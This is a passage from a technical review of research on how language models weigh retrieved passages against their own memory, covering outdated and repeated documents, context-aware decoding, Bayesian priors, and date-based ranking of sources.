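| Stable fact | The passage agrees with what the model should already know. | The model should reject it. Models accepted it 57.8% to 94.0% of the time. |

A model that treated every passage alike would accept true updates and false passages about stable facts at the same rate, so the useful measure is the gap between the two rates for one model. Even if one model had the best figure in each range, it would accept true updates only about 1.4 times as often as false claims about stable facts (83.2% against 57.8%). By comparison, the careful reader in the change-rate model gave a new mayor a probability of 0.87 and a new birthplace 0.04 on equally good evidence.

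To respond correctly, the model has to detect that the passage contradicts the answer it would otherwise have given, and then identify whether the fact can change over time. It should use the passage's answer for a fact that can change, such as who a city's mayor is, and keep its own for one that can't, such as a person's birthplace.

A tester can check the steps separately by asking for the answer without the passage, then whether the passage agrees with that answer, then whether the fact is of a kind that changes, and finally the original question with the passage present. If a model gets the two middle questions right but still repeats a false birthplace from the passage, the failure is in the last step. The last step seems a likely place for the failure, since Fierro and colleagues could tell from the activations of much older models whether a fact was of a kind that changes. Those models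 may contain the information without using it to choose an answer.

A model could complete all three steps and still accept a hoax about a new mayor. Knowing that mayors change does not help it tell a true report of a new mayor from a false one. For that, it would need to know how reliable the source is.

Adding a date to the passage should help with the third step, because a page from after the training cutoff can report a change that the model could not have learned. But a false page can have a recent date as easily as a true one, and the date should make almost no difference for a fact that doesn't change, such as a birthplace. Date labels on passages helped the small models in the Vietnamese test only a little.

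### Whether changeable facts are harder to update

If models took into account that some facts change over time, a passage that contradicts their memory would change their answers more often for those facts. Two studies from 2024 reached opposite conclusions about whether it does.

Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *DYNAMICQA*, took questions with Wikipedia passages and replaced the answer in each passage with a similar name. Llama 2 switched to the passage's answer for 78% of static facts but only 61% of temporal facts, which change over time. The gap was in the same direction for Mistral (19 points) and Qwen2 (17 points). Marjanović and colleagues concluded that retrieval will work least well for the facts that change most often, which would be a problem for anyone relying on it to correct outdated answers.

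Fierro and colleagues had found the reverse in most of their models, using prompts that asked a model to imagine a new answer. They selected facts that each model already recalled correctly and confidently, so missing knowledge doesn't explain the difference. The pattern also held for the most frequently mentioned subjects.

In *Temporal Fact Conflicts in LLMs*, Dey, Ounis and colleagues (2026) reproduced the results of both studies, then ran each study's method on the other's data. To do so, they had Llama 3.3 write Wikipedia-style passages for the facts that Fierro and colleagues had used. They tested one model, the chat version of Llama 2, in all four combinations of method and data.

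| Source of the facts | Method | Unchanging facts updated | Changeable facts updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marjanović and colleagues | Passage | 73% | 58% |
| Marjanović and colleagues | "Imagine that..." | 44% | 27% |
| Fierro and colleagues | Passage | 70% | 80% |
| Fierro and colleagues | "Imagine that..." | 39% | 52% |

The direction of the difference depends on which set of facts the model gets, not on the method. Other models mostly show the same pattern. The main exception is the base version of Llama 2, which shows practically no difference on the facts from Marjanović and colleagues when asked to imagine.

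The two datasets define a changeable fact differently. Fierro and colleagues classify facts by kind, so a footballer's club counts as mutable. Marjanović and colleagues classify them by how often people edited the Wikidata entry, and use the same kinds of fact in their changeable and unchangeable groups. A film's director can therefore be labelled temporal, although it doesn't change once the film is finished. Dey and colleagues point out that more than half of the facts labelled temporal (1,369 of 2,495) had only two recorded edits, which may reflect a corrected error or a synonym.

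They also found problems with the measures. Marjanović and colleagues had introduced a *coherent persuasion score*. They sample ten answers without the passage and ten with it, group answers that mean the same thing, and compare the groups' average token probabilities:

$$CP = \frac{1}{R\,U}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\sum_{u=1}^{U} \mathrm{KL}(p_{g_r}, p_{g_u})$$

Here $R$ and $U$ are the numbers of groups without and with the passage, and KL is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A high score means the passage shifted the model's probabilities a lot, but not necessarily toward the passage's answer. The published definition of $p_g$ also differs from the released code. A separate bug caused answers given without a passage to be compared with the false substitute as well as the true answer. Fixing it raised the accuracies measured without a passage by 67% to 84% in relative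 terms, but did not change the conclusion about persuasion.

Dey and colleagues consider it an open question whether passages reliably resolve conflicts over time. On the narrower dispute, the evidence favours Fierro and colleagues, because their labels better match which facts can actually change and their result holds with ordinary passages as well as "imagine" ones. But with passages, the advantage was only 9 points for Llama 2 and 4 for Qwen2, and both models still accepted 64% to 70% of false passages about facts that cannot change.

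The result may not hold at every model size. With "imagine" prompts, the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 accepted changes to mutable facts 10 points more often than changes to unchanging facts with one answer. The 1-billion and 12-billion-parameter versions accepted changes to mutable facts less often, but by less than one point. Gaps this small are better read as ties, although Dey and colleagues describe mutable facts as harder to update for those two models.

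### How size, fame and wording change the outcome

A larger model has learned more, so its memory might be harder to overturn. *Memory vs. Context?* tests this on 31 models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral families, with up to 32 billion parameters. Most of the prompts, 47,299 about 218 countries, give a false sentence such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then ask for the capital. Smaller sets cover athletes, authors, companies and languages.

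Larger models did keep their memorized answers more often. The rank correlation between size and reliance on memory was 0.48 for capitals and about 0.8 for athletes, authors and companies. Some of the stronger correlations are misleading, because small models often haven't memorized the fact at all. No GPT-2 model, and no Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters, could name the book authors even when the prompt contained no false sentence. The correlations for capitals (0.48) and official languages (0.43) are better evidence, since all but the smallest models had memorized those facts.

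Researchers haven't settled whether larger models are more or less likely to update their answers. Kortukov and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger GPT-3 models updated more often than smaller ones. Every contradicting sentence in the 31-model study is false, so a model that keeps its own answer is correct. A large model that rejects the claim that London is the capital of Poland might still accept a plausible page about a new mayor.

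How often a country is mentioned has a less consistent effect. In 17 of the 31 models, answers about frequently mentioned countries were clearly harder to overturn, but in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, frequency made no difference. Qwen3 may have trained on so much text (a reported 36 trillion tokens) that it learned even obscure countries thoroughly. Alternatively, the study estimated frequency from general word counts, which may not match Qwen3's training data.

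Training after pretraining also changed how often models gave the memorised answer, but not in a consistent direction. Compared with their base versions, the post-trained Qwen3 models gave it 13 points less often. The Ministral models trained to follow instructions gave it 21 points more often, while those trained for reasoning gave it 5 points less often. An operator who switches versions of a model therefore can't assume the new one will treat passages the same way.

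The wording of the prompt had the largest effect. With the same model and the same false sentence, changing only how the prompt asked for the capital shifted reliance on memory by as much as 95 points. The 95-point difference was in one Qwen3 model, between an ordinary question and an unfinished sentence that began "Of course, the capital of". Few users would write the unfinished sentence, but a program that fills in templates might.

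Surrounding text also matters. Replacing the single false sentence with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens made all 31 models more likely to give the false answer, by a median of 19 points. Coherence may not be the only reason. When the experimenters put 128 tokens about plant cells between the false sentence and the question, one Pythia model went from giving the false answer 29% of the time to 93%. In other model families, the same filler often made the false answer less likely, by up to 39 points.

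When true sentences about other countries' capitals came between a false passage and the question, the Pythia models gave the false answer less often as that added text got longer. Related text in that position can apparently make a model return to the answer it remembers. If this also happens when the passage is a true update, the current page should go directly before the question, though this needs testing on the system in use.

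Therefore, a single figure for how much a model relies on supplied passages is nearly meaningless. A tester needs to use the deployed prompt, with the passage in its usual position and the usual text around it.

### Making the passage count for more

When a model doesn't use a current passage it has been given, an engineer can increase the passage's influence on each word of the answer. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) describe a method for doing this, *context-aware decoding*, in *Trusting Your Evidence*. In their example of the problem, LLaMA was given a document listing Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022 and still answered that Argentina had won two.

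The method runs the model twice for each token, once with the passage $c$ and once without it. It then favours the tokens that the passage made more likely:

$$\tilde p(y) \propto p(y \mid c, x)\left(\frac{p(y \mid c, x)}{p(y \mid x)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $x$ is the question and the answer so far, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives ordinary decoding. Shi and colleagues used 0.5 for summaries and 1 for knowledge conflicts.

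Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.90 and B 0.05 without the page, and 0.60 and 0.35 with it. All other answers share 0.05 in both cases. Ordinary decoding would still pick A. With $\alpha = 1$, A's weight is $0.60 \times (0.60/0.90) = 0.40$ and B's is $0.35 \times (0.35/0.05) = 2.45$. The other answers keep 0.05. After rescaling the weights to sum to 1, B has a probability of about 0.84. With $\alpha = 0.5$, B has 0.63.

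Shi and colleagues tested the method on Natural Questions with the original passages and with passages whose answers were swapped at random. The figures are the percentages of answers that matched the passage.

| Model | Swapped passage, ordinary | Swapped passage, context-aware | Original passage, ordinary | Original passage, context-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 30B | 9.6 | 37.7 | 23.8 | 34.0 |
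| GPT-Neo 20B | 16.1 | 36.8 | 22.8 | 32.1 |
| OPT 30B | 14.7 | 29.0 | 29.4 | 35.5 |
| FLAN-T5 11B | 73.0 | 77.1 | 85.5 | 82.5 |

The first three are base models that were poor at reading the passage even when it was correct. FLAN-T5, which was trained to follow instructions (including on these questions), gained only 4 points on swapped passages and lost 3 on the originals. Current models are more like FLAN-T5 in this respect, so the large gains in the first three rows are weak evidence of how much the method would help them.

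The test also counts repeating a randomly swapped name as success. This is a reasonable way to measure faithfulness to the passage, but it gives a model credit for repeating false statements. The formula doesn't account for whether the passage is correct, so if a false page about a birthplace produced the same probabilities, the method would also raise the false answer to 0.84.

### Why a conflict needs a prior

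Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, argue that no fixed rule for following passages can work everywhere. Score a system +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. If a share $\pi$ of the passages that give an answer are right, a rule that ignores $\pi$ has an expected score of

$$S(\pi) = \pi\,S(1) + (1-\pi)\,S(0)$$

where $S(1)$ is its score on right passages and $S(0)$ its score on wrong ones. This is a straight line. A system that knew $\pi$ could switch to whichever rule is best at that value, so its score would always be at least as high as any one line.

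The GRACE benchmark keeps each question fixed and changes only the facts supplied with it. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, reading in the ordinary way, scored 55.7 on correct contexts and −19.1 on incorrect ones (scores multiplied by 100). On a mix of the two, more than about 26% of the contexts would have to be correct for the model to outscore a system that always declined to answer.

Amplifying the context makes the line steeper. Pham and Tran looked at 267 cases in which Llama knew the answer but the context was wrong:

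| Method | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reading | 19.9% |
| Context-aware decoding | 47.9% |
| AdaCAD | 69.7% |

All three methods gave the right answer only 11% to 13% of the time. The amplification mostly turned refusals to answer into errors. AdaCAD is a version of context-aware decoding that sets $\alpha$ separately for each token, according to how much the passage changes the model's probabilities. It scored highest of any method on right contexts, at 66.8, and among the lowest on wrong ones.

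AdaCAD's weakness is that a large change in probabilities shows that the passage and the memory disagree, but not which is right. On wrong contexts, its average weight was nearly the same whether the model knew the answer (0.375) or not (0.367). Of the three steps, the method detects the conflict and acts on it, but skips the judgement in between.

Bayes' rule shows what is missing. Among cases where the two sources disagree, let $\rho_c$ be how often the context is right and $\rho_m$ how often the memory is. After seeing evidence $E$,

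$$\log\frac{P(\text{context right} \mid E)}{P(\text{memory right} \mid E)} = \log\frac{\rho_c}{\rho_m} + \log\frac{P(E \mid \text{context right})}{P(E \mid \text{memory right})}$$

The first term on the right is the prior, and it depends on where the system is in use. Pham and Tran built a system that estimates the second term and lets the operator set the prior. The model first writes down what it knows, six times over, and a small trained network judges how reliable each statement is. A second trained component gives each candidate answer a probability $P$. It adjusts the answers that come from the context, using the operator's $\pi$ and the share $\pi_0 = 0.25$ of fully correct contexts in its training data:

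$$\operatorname{logit} P' = \operatorname{logit} P + \operatorname{logit} \pi - \operatorname{logit} \pi_0$$

The logit is the logarithm of the odds. If an answer starts at $P = 0.6$, its probability rises to 0.98 when the operator expects 90% of contexts to be right, and falls to 0.33 when the operator expects 10%. The system answers only when its best candidate has a probability above one half.

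With $\pi$ set to the true share, this system beat the best fixed method by 21 points with Qwen3.5 and 4 points with Llama when half the contexts were right. The advantage shrank toward zero as the share of correct contexts approached 100%. On a set of housing-law questions where the model's own knowledge was poor, the system scored 2.0 with Qwen3.5, while ordinary reading scored 11.4.

The contexts in GRACE contain errors rather than newer facts, so these results are only limited evidence of how the system handles facts that have changed. The system trusts a memory partly because the model gives the same answer every time. A model would probably name the former mayor every time too, so its outdated memory would look reliable. The housing-law result suggests that the system may do poorly when the memory is wrong.

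A single prior for the whole system is also too coarse when some facts change and others don't. Suppose users ask 1,000 questions, 900 about stable facts and 100 about facts that changed after training. The model is right about 99% of the stable facts and outdated on all the changed ones. Each question comes with one passage, and 98% of the passages are right for both kinds of fact. If errors are independent, the conflicts are roughly these:

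| Kind of fact | Conflicts | Passage right | Passage wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Changed | 100 | 98 | 2 |
| All | 127 | 107 | 20 |

Overall, the passage is right in 84% of conflicts, so a system that used the same prior for every conflict and had no other evidence would always follow the passage. That would be correct for the changed facts, but it would replace a right answer with a wrong one in 18 of the 27 conflicts over stable facts. The sources are equally reliable for both kinds of fact, but the priors differ because the model's memory is good for stable facts and out of date for changed ones.

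An operator can estimate these priors by collecting a few hundred real conflicts, sorting them by kind of fact and checking which side was right. The change-rate model can supply a starting value for kinds with too few examples. The sample needs to consist of conflicts rather than passages in general. Here, 98% of all the passages are right, so checking them all would not reveal the problem with stable facts.

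## When retrieved passages repeat the old fact and only one gives the new

If a town's mayor changed recently, a search will often return several pages that name the old mayor and only one that names the new one. In the change-rate model, the extra old pages hardly matter, but a language model that counts pages would give the old mayor a higher probability with each one.

Phan and Nguyen found that placing a single old passage beside a new one raised the share of outdated answers from small models. There is less evidence about how models respond to several old passages and one new one, and most experiments that vary the number of passages leave out their dates.

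### Repeated text and independent sources

Two pages that agree could influence a model because they come from two sources, which is reasonable if the sources are independent, or simply because the same words appear twice. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) separated these effects using fictional people, buildings and organisations, so that the models could not rely on memory.

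Each test item had two small tables about the same entity that differed in one value, such as a person's nationality, and the model had to choose between the two values. Schuster and colleagues first measured the probability of each answer with no sources named, then measured how much that probability changed when they attributed each table to an invented source. Measuring the change removes any bias toward the value itself. They used 7,440 pairs of tables, each in both orders, and 13 open-weight models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters.

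All 13 models favoured a table with a source over one without. Overall, they ranked government agencies first and newspapers second, ahead of private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. This is a sensible default, but it could favour an outdated fact, for example when an official directory still lists the old mayor and a resident's post names the new one.

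Schuster and colleagues then tested one government table against social media users in three arrangements. The last column gives the average change in preference from the baseline of one government table against one social media table.

| Arrangement | Tables with the social media value | Different users behind it | Change in preference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 2 | 1 | 30.0 |
| Two-table majority | 2 | 2 | 33.9 |
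| One-table majority | 1 | 2 | 6.2 |

Repeating the same text shifted the models' preferences far more than adding a second source. Showing one social media user's table twice added no information, but it shifted preferences by about 30 points and made every model favour the social media value over the government's. Naming a second user without repeating the table shifted preferences by only 6 points, and the models still favoured the government's value. When the table already appeared twice, attributing the copy to a different user added about 4 points.

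A careful reader would do almost the reverse, giving weight to a second independent report and none to a copy.

The result suggests a simple remedy of merging identical passages into one and listing all their sources above it. The model would still have a record of which sources agree, without the repeated text. Real pages seldom match word for word, though, so the software would also have to recognise rewordings.

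Instructions work less well. Schuster and colleagues told the models to assess each source's credibility and not to let simple repetition influence the answer. This weakened the effect of repetition, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking of sources.

They had more success with fine-tuning. They trained a copy of Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters to respond to a repeated table as the original model responded to a single one. If $U$ is a prompt without repetition, $R$ is the same prompt with one table repeated, $f_t$ is the original model and $f_s$ is the copy, training minimises

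$$\mathcal{L} = 0.2\,D_{KL}\big(f_t(U)\,\|\,f_s(U)\big) + 0.8\,D_{KL}\big(f_t(U)\,\|\,f_s(R)\big)$$

The first KL term keeps the copy close to the original on ordinary prompts, and the second penalises any change that repetition causes.

This training, combined with a prompt about credibility, cut the repetition effect by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55, in tests of a government source against a table with no source. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government. In tests against social media users, the effect fell by 78.3%, although neither kind of source had appeared in the training.

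After training, the model also responded more similarly to one-table and two-table majorities, so it may now give little weight to genuine agreement between sources. Training also preserves the original model's ranking, so if that model would have favored the outdated official directory, the trained model will too.

### Rewordings of one document

Web pages that repeat an old fact usually do so in different words. Naphade (2026) tested this situation in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* with GroupQA, a set of 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable. Each question comes with about nine paragraphs from the web, without their publication dates or URLs.

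When the prompt included all the paragraphs, four models agreed with the majority of paragraphs 68% to 73% of the time. This is weak evidence that the models count how many paragraphs support each answer, because they changed only 10% to 22% of their original answers. On many questions, they would have agreed with the majority without reading the paragraphs.

A more direct test used only paragraphs that opposed the model's original answer, adding them one at a time, up to ten. Naphade used a sample of 200 questions to compare different documents with rewordings of a single document.

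| Model | Answers changed, different documents | Answers changed, rewordings | Average number needed, different documents | Average number needed, rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

Different documents were more persuasive than rewordings when there were only one or two, but with enough documents, rewordings changed more answers in every model.

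Naphade concludes that models favour redundant evidence over independent evidence, but the gap of 6 to 12 points may have other explanations. The questions average fewer than five documents per side, so the test may have run out of different documents, whereas a language model can write as many rewordings as needed. The rewordings may also be clearer than the web paragraphs, three quarters of which Naphade's labelling models rated as weak evidence. It seems safer to conclude that rewordings are about as persuasive as independent documents. Even that is a problem if nine news sites carry light edits of the same old article.

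The same experiments also produced some contrary evidence. When the context started with one document on each side, models needed more additional documents to change their answers, and rewordings lost some of their influence. Different documents then had a larger effect than rewordings on Llama-3.1-70B, though rewordings were still sometimes stronger in smaller models.

This finding is encouraging because a context with both sides present is closer to a search that returns old and new pages. But Schuster and colleagues also showed their models both sides, and repetition had a large effect even on models with 70 and 72 billion parameters. They repeated exact copies of tables about fictional entities, while Naphade's models had prior answers to real questions. Either difference might explain the disagreement, and an operator shouldn't count on a large model to discount repetition on its own.

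### Whether the lone passage gets a mention

For some questions, the best response gives more than one answer. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, built RAMDocs, a dataset based on names that several people share. A model asked when Michael Jordan was born should give 1963 for the basketball player and 1956 for the professor. A response counts as correct only if it includes every valid answer and no false ones.

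In one test of Llama 3.3 70B on 200 questions, each question had two valid answers, one supported by a single document and the other by one to three. As the imbalance grew, accuracy with an ordinary prompt fell by up to 8%. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the model leaving out the less supported answer. With a changed fact, the equivalent would be a reply that gives the old answer and doesn't mention that a retrieved page gives the new one.

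In another test, each of two valid answers had one document, and one to three more documents gave a false answer. Accuracy fell by 46%, a much worse result, but the model had to reject the false documents without knowing which sources to trust. Unlike these documents, old pages about a mayor were true when written, and their dates can explain the disagreement.

Wang and colleagues also tried giving each document to a separate run of the model, so that no run starts with information about how many documents agree. Another run then combines the answers, and the process repeats for up to three rounds. This reduced the damage from an imbalance. But on the full dataset it raised Llama's score only from 32.6% to 34.4%, and it required at least one extra model call per document. The run that combines the answers can also still count how many agree.

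### Real outdated text beside current text

In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from 2024 to find sentences whose facts had changed, then had a language model write questions about them. They tested three models on 10,000 of these questions.

The prompts favoured the current answer by including today's date, each passage's date of last modification, and an instruction to prioritise the most current information. In the comparison below, every prompt has four passages, one of which gives the current answer. In the "with" columns, another gives the outdated answer. The remaining passages are merely related to the question.

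| Model | Correct, without outdated passage | Correct, with one | Wrong, without outdated passage | Wrong, with one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.7% | 80.8% | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.4% | 68.5% | 5.2% | 19.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76.2% | 53.7% | 4.1% | 19.9% |

One outdated passage lowered scores by 12 to 22 points, so outdated passages can hurt performance even when they aren't the majority. The old and new passages come from versions of the same article and can be almost identical apart from the changed detail. A news story that explains the change might be easier for a model to use.

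The order of the passages also affected accuracy, but which order worked better depended on the model. With only the current and outdated passages in the prompt, Llama 3.1 70B was right 90% of the time when the newer one came first and 75% when it came last. Qwen2.5 7B was right 42% of the time with the newer passage first and 70% with it last. An operator who sorts passages by date therefore has to test both orders.

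Ouyang and colleagues also asked the models whether each passage was current. Llama 3.1 70B answered the question correctly 93% of the time when it judged both passages correctly, and 25% of the time when it misjudged both. Some of that gap may arise because some questions are easier overall. When the model recognised that the outdated passage was outdated but misjudged the current one, it still answered wrongly 36% of the time.

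HoH never includes more than one outdated passage. Özer and Yıldız (2025), in *Question Answering under Temporal Conflict*, come closer to real repetition. They asked questions such as which team LeBron James played for in 2014, and supplied either the Wikipedia page from soon after that year or all the yearly versions up to then, which can repeat the same old facts many times. In both cases, software selected the 12 most relevant pieces of text for the model to read.

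Three models were 2 to 7 points less accurate when given all the versions than when given the single page. Repetition may explain some of the drop, but selecting from a longer text is also harder, and the experiment doesn't control how many of the 12 pieces gave an old answer.

Newer text can also cause models to get questions wrong that they had answered correctly from memory. This happened with 15% to 20% of those questions when models read an entire page from soon after the year in question, and with 22% to 24% when they read the latest version, which also covers later years.

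Özer and Yıldız propose organising the facts before answering. The model extracts each relevant fact with its date, stores it in a list, and answers from the list alone. On questions the models had got wrong from memory, this method was 81% to 83% accurate, compared with 72% to 78% for ordinary retrieval from the single page. The gain was larger when the text was a collection of dated news articles and the answer had to include every value over time. There, the method scored 69% to 76% and ordinary retrieval scored 39% to 68%. In the mayor example, ten articles could become one entry for A in 2024 and one for B in 2026, if the software merges duplicates.

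### When the search finds only the old document

Sometimes a search misses the current page. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) studied whether an outdated document then overturns an answer the model would have got right on its own. They collected 317 reversals from official sources: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. One is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to end the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts had deferred to federal agencies for four decades.

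For each model, the researchers kept only the questions it answered correctly with no document. They then added one outdated document and counted how often the model no longer answered correctly.

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |

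Larger models were not consistently safer. Even GPT-5.5, which got 92% to 100% of the questions right without a document, abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers. It did better in the other fields, abandoning 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy.

The figures in the table partly measure how readily the models obey the prompt, which called the old document the "most current" documentation and told the model to follow it over prior knowledge. Ahmed and colleagues tested the label and the instruction separately on the medical questions. With no instruction and a neutral heading that gave only the document's year, Qwen2.5 7B lost 37% of its correct answers and Llama 3.1 8B lost 30%. The "most current" label alone raised the loss to 61% for Qwen and 34% for Llama, and the instruction alone raised it to 75% and 66%.

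The neutral figures are the better estimate of an old document's own effect. In the other three domains, they were 29% to 44% for Qwen and 15% to 17% for Llama. But many real systems instruct the model to rely on the retrieved text, and their operators should expect results closer to the higher figures.

As a control, Ahmed and colleagues replaced each outdated medical document with a current one in the same format. None of the six models changed a correct answer to a wrong one, and they corrected 97% to 100% of their wrong answers. This shows that the models can use documents, but they may be copying whatever a document says.

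The test leaves out questions that the model cannot answer unaided. On those questions, the old document and the model's memory may both contain the outdated answer, with nothing in the prompt to contradict it.

### Stating when the old evidence stopped applying

Many old rules are still in force, so a document's date alone doesn't show whether its rule still applies. Ahmed and colleagues therefore tested whether it helps to state when the old evidence stopped applying. They used 50 reversals with a clear end date and asked each question as of two dates, one before the change and one after. The old document and the two answer options were the same both times.

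The score is the share of old answers at the earlier date minus the share at the later date. A model that switches every time scores 1, and one that ignores the date scores 0.

| Model | Dates only | End date stated in a sentence | End date stated in a small table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

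When the end date was stated, the two large models switched almost every time. This is a big improvement, but stating the end date also makes the task much easier, because the model only has to check whether the question's date is later. Consistent with this, some of the model components that carried the effect were also active when the models compared ordinary dates or checked a number against a threshold.

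The low scores for dates alone are partly due to missing information, since a reader who knows only that a guideline dates from 2015 cannot tell whether anyone has withdrawn it. The score also doesn't distinguish a model that always gives the old answer from one that always gives the new one.

Models are poor at judging whether a document is out of date, so the end date has to come from a more reliable source. When asked whether documents were current, Llama 3.1 8B labelled all 87 outdated medical documents as superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. Even though it recognised the outdated documents, when instructed to follow them it gave wrong answers to 35 of 53 questions that it had answered correctly without a document. The nine recent models that Sobhani and colleagues tested on customs documents detected only 26.7% of the time that a supplied version did not apply to the question's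 date.

Official records of what replaced what are better, but they have gaps, and a gap can be worse than having no record. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested models that check whether an answer cites an internet technical standard that is still in force. The checking model saw the title, date and abstract of the old and new standards, and in some runs it also saw a line from a record of replacements. Shah and colleagues had deleted half the record's entries, so for 24 replaced standards the line wrongly listed the old one as in force.

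| Checking model | Outdated citations caught from the texts alone | Caught with the incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

Changing the line to "no replacement recorded", which was true, didn't solve the problem. A warning that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for every model except Gemma, but it also brought back false alarms about standards that a later document had updated but not replaced. When a record lists no replacement for a document, leaving the line out is probably safer than writing "in force".

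### Do dates cancel the effect of repetition?

The best evidence that models don't simply count passages comes from Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*. They used 144 questions about recent facts, with real web pages and their dates. Adding outdated pages to the current evidence lowered accuracy by 6 to 8 points in three recent models. For one of them, GPT-5.4-mini, neither the number of outdated pages nor the position of the current page made a significant difference.

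If the model simply chose the answer that most pages supported, its accuracy would fall steeply as outdated pages accumulated. Dates and lengthy reasoning may both have helped the model here, but with 144 questions, the test could easily have missed a difference of a few points. The outdated pages may also support several different old answers, so adding more of them does not necessarily repeat any one answer more often.

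Hu and colleagues then swapped the dates of the current and outdated pages, which lowered GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy by 7.3 points from the 64.6% it had scored with the true dates. It probably still answered most of the same questions correctly. The model evidently uses dates, but it must also rely on other clues in the text.

Other kinds of misleading pages did more harm. Some were newer than the right page but answered a slightly different question, such as which performer, rather than which person, has won the most awards. Adding these increased GPT-5.4-mini's loss from 6 to 15 points. Adding fabricated claims and old claims republished under new dates increased it to 28 points, or 37 when the pages' web addresses were hidden. A system that always picks the newest page would do badly on all of these.

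None of these experiments varies the number and the dates of the passages together. Schuster and colleagues, Naphade, and Wang and colleagues vary the number but not the dates. HoH shows dates but has only one outdated passage. Ahmed and colleagues put two outdated documents and one current one in a search index, but they use the index to test a ranking method. Hu and colleagues vary the number and the dates in separate tests.

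An experiment that combined them could work as follows:

1. Invent 500 towns, so that no model remembers their mayors. Write one passage that names B as mayor of each town, and one, three or ten passages that name A.
2. Give the passages one of four sets of dates: A's from 2024 and B's from 2026, all from the same day in 2026, A's from 2026 and B's from 2024, or no dates.
3. When there are several passages naming A, make them independent reports in one version and rewordings of a single report in another.
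4. Add unrelated passages so that every prompt has the same length, and vary the position of the passage that names B.
5. Ask who is mayor as of a date just after the newest passage, and repeat everything with a fact that cannot change, such as the mayor's birthplace.

This makes 20 combinations, or 10,000 prompts about mayors and 10,000 about birthplaces. With 500 towns in each combination, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 6 percentage points between two combinations.

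The change-rate model supplies the standard for comparison. With the same rate of change and reliabilities as before, the probability that B is mayor should be:

| Dates of the passages | One names A | Three name A | Ten name A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's 2024, B's 2026, independent | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| All on the same day, independent | 0.49 | 0.0001 | almost 0 |
| All on the same day, rewordings of one report | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
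| A's 2026, B's 2024, independent | 0.08 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

If a model gives B less often across the top row, it is treating old reports as evidence about the present. If its answers change across the third row, it is responding to repeated text. A model that always gives the newest page's answer could do well in the top row, but its answers to the birthplace questions would reveal this.

### Tracing one outdated answer to its passages

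An operator can run a small version of this test on a real failure by reducing the retrieved passages to the current one and a single old one. If the answer becomes current, the extra old passages were probably the cause, and merging duplicates or extracting dated facts first is worth trying. Software can also remove old passages before they reach the model.

If the model still gives the outdated answer when it has one old passage and one current one, repetition is not the main problem. The next changes to try are reordering the two passages, adding a visible date to each, and adding a sentence stating when the old information stopped applying. Another test is to delete the old passage. If the model still gives the old answer, the cause is either what it learned in training or how it processes the current passage.

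Asking the model which passage decided its answer is unreliable. Naphade removed documents one at a time to find the one that most affected Llama-3.1-70B's answer, then asked the model to identify it. The model picked the right document on 26% of 200 questions.

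## Ranking and filtering documents by date and by what has replaced them

Retrieval software chooses which passages a model reads. It can choose them by date or by records of which document replaced which. An outdated page that it leaves out can't mislead the model, but the software can also miss the only current page or give a low rank to an old rule that still applies.

### Why similarity search mixes up versions

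Most retrieval systems use an *embedding model*, which turns each passage into a list of numbers so that passages about similar things get similar lists. These systems convert the question in the same way and return the passages whose lists are closest to it. They usually measure closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match and near 0 for unrelated text.

Two versions of a document share most of their words, so they get almost the same score for how well they match a question. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy whose limit changes from "30 days" to "60 days". A question about the limit matches both versions about equally well. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) describes the same problem with successive versions of an article of law.

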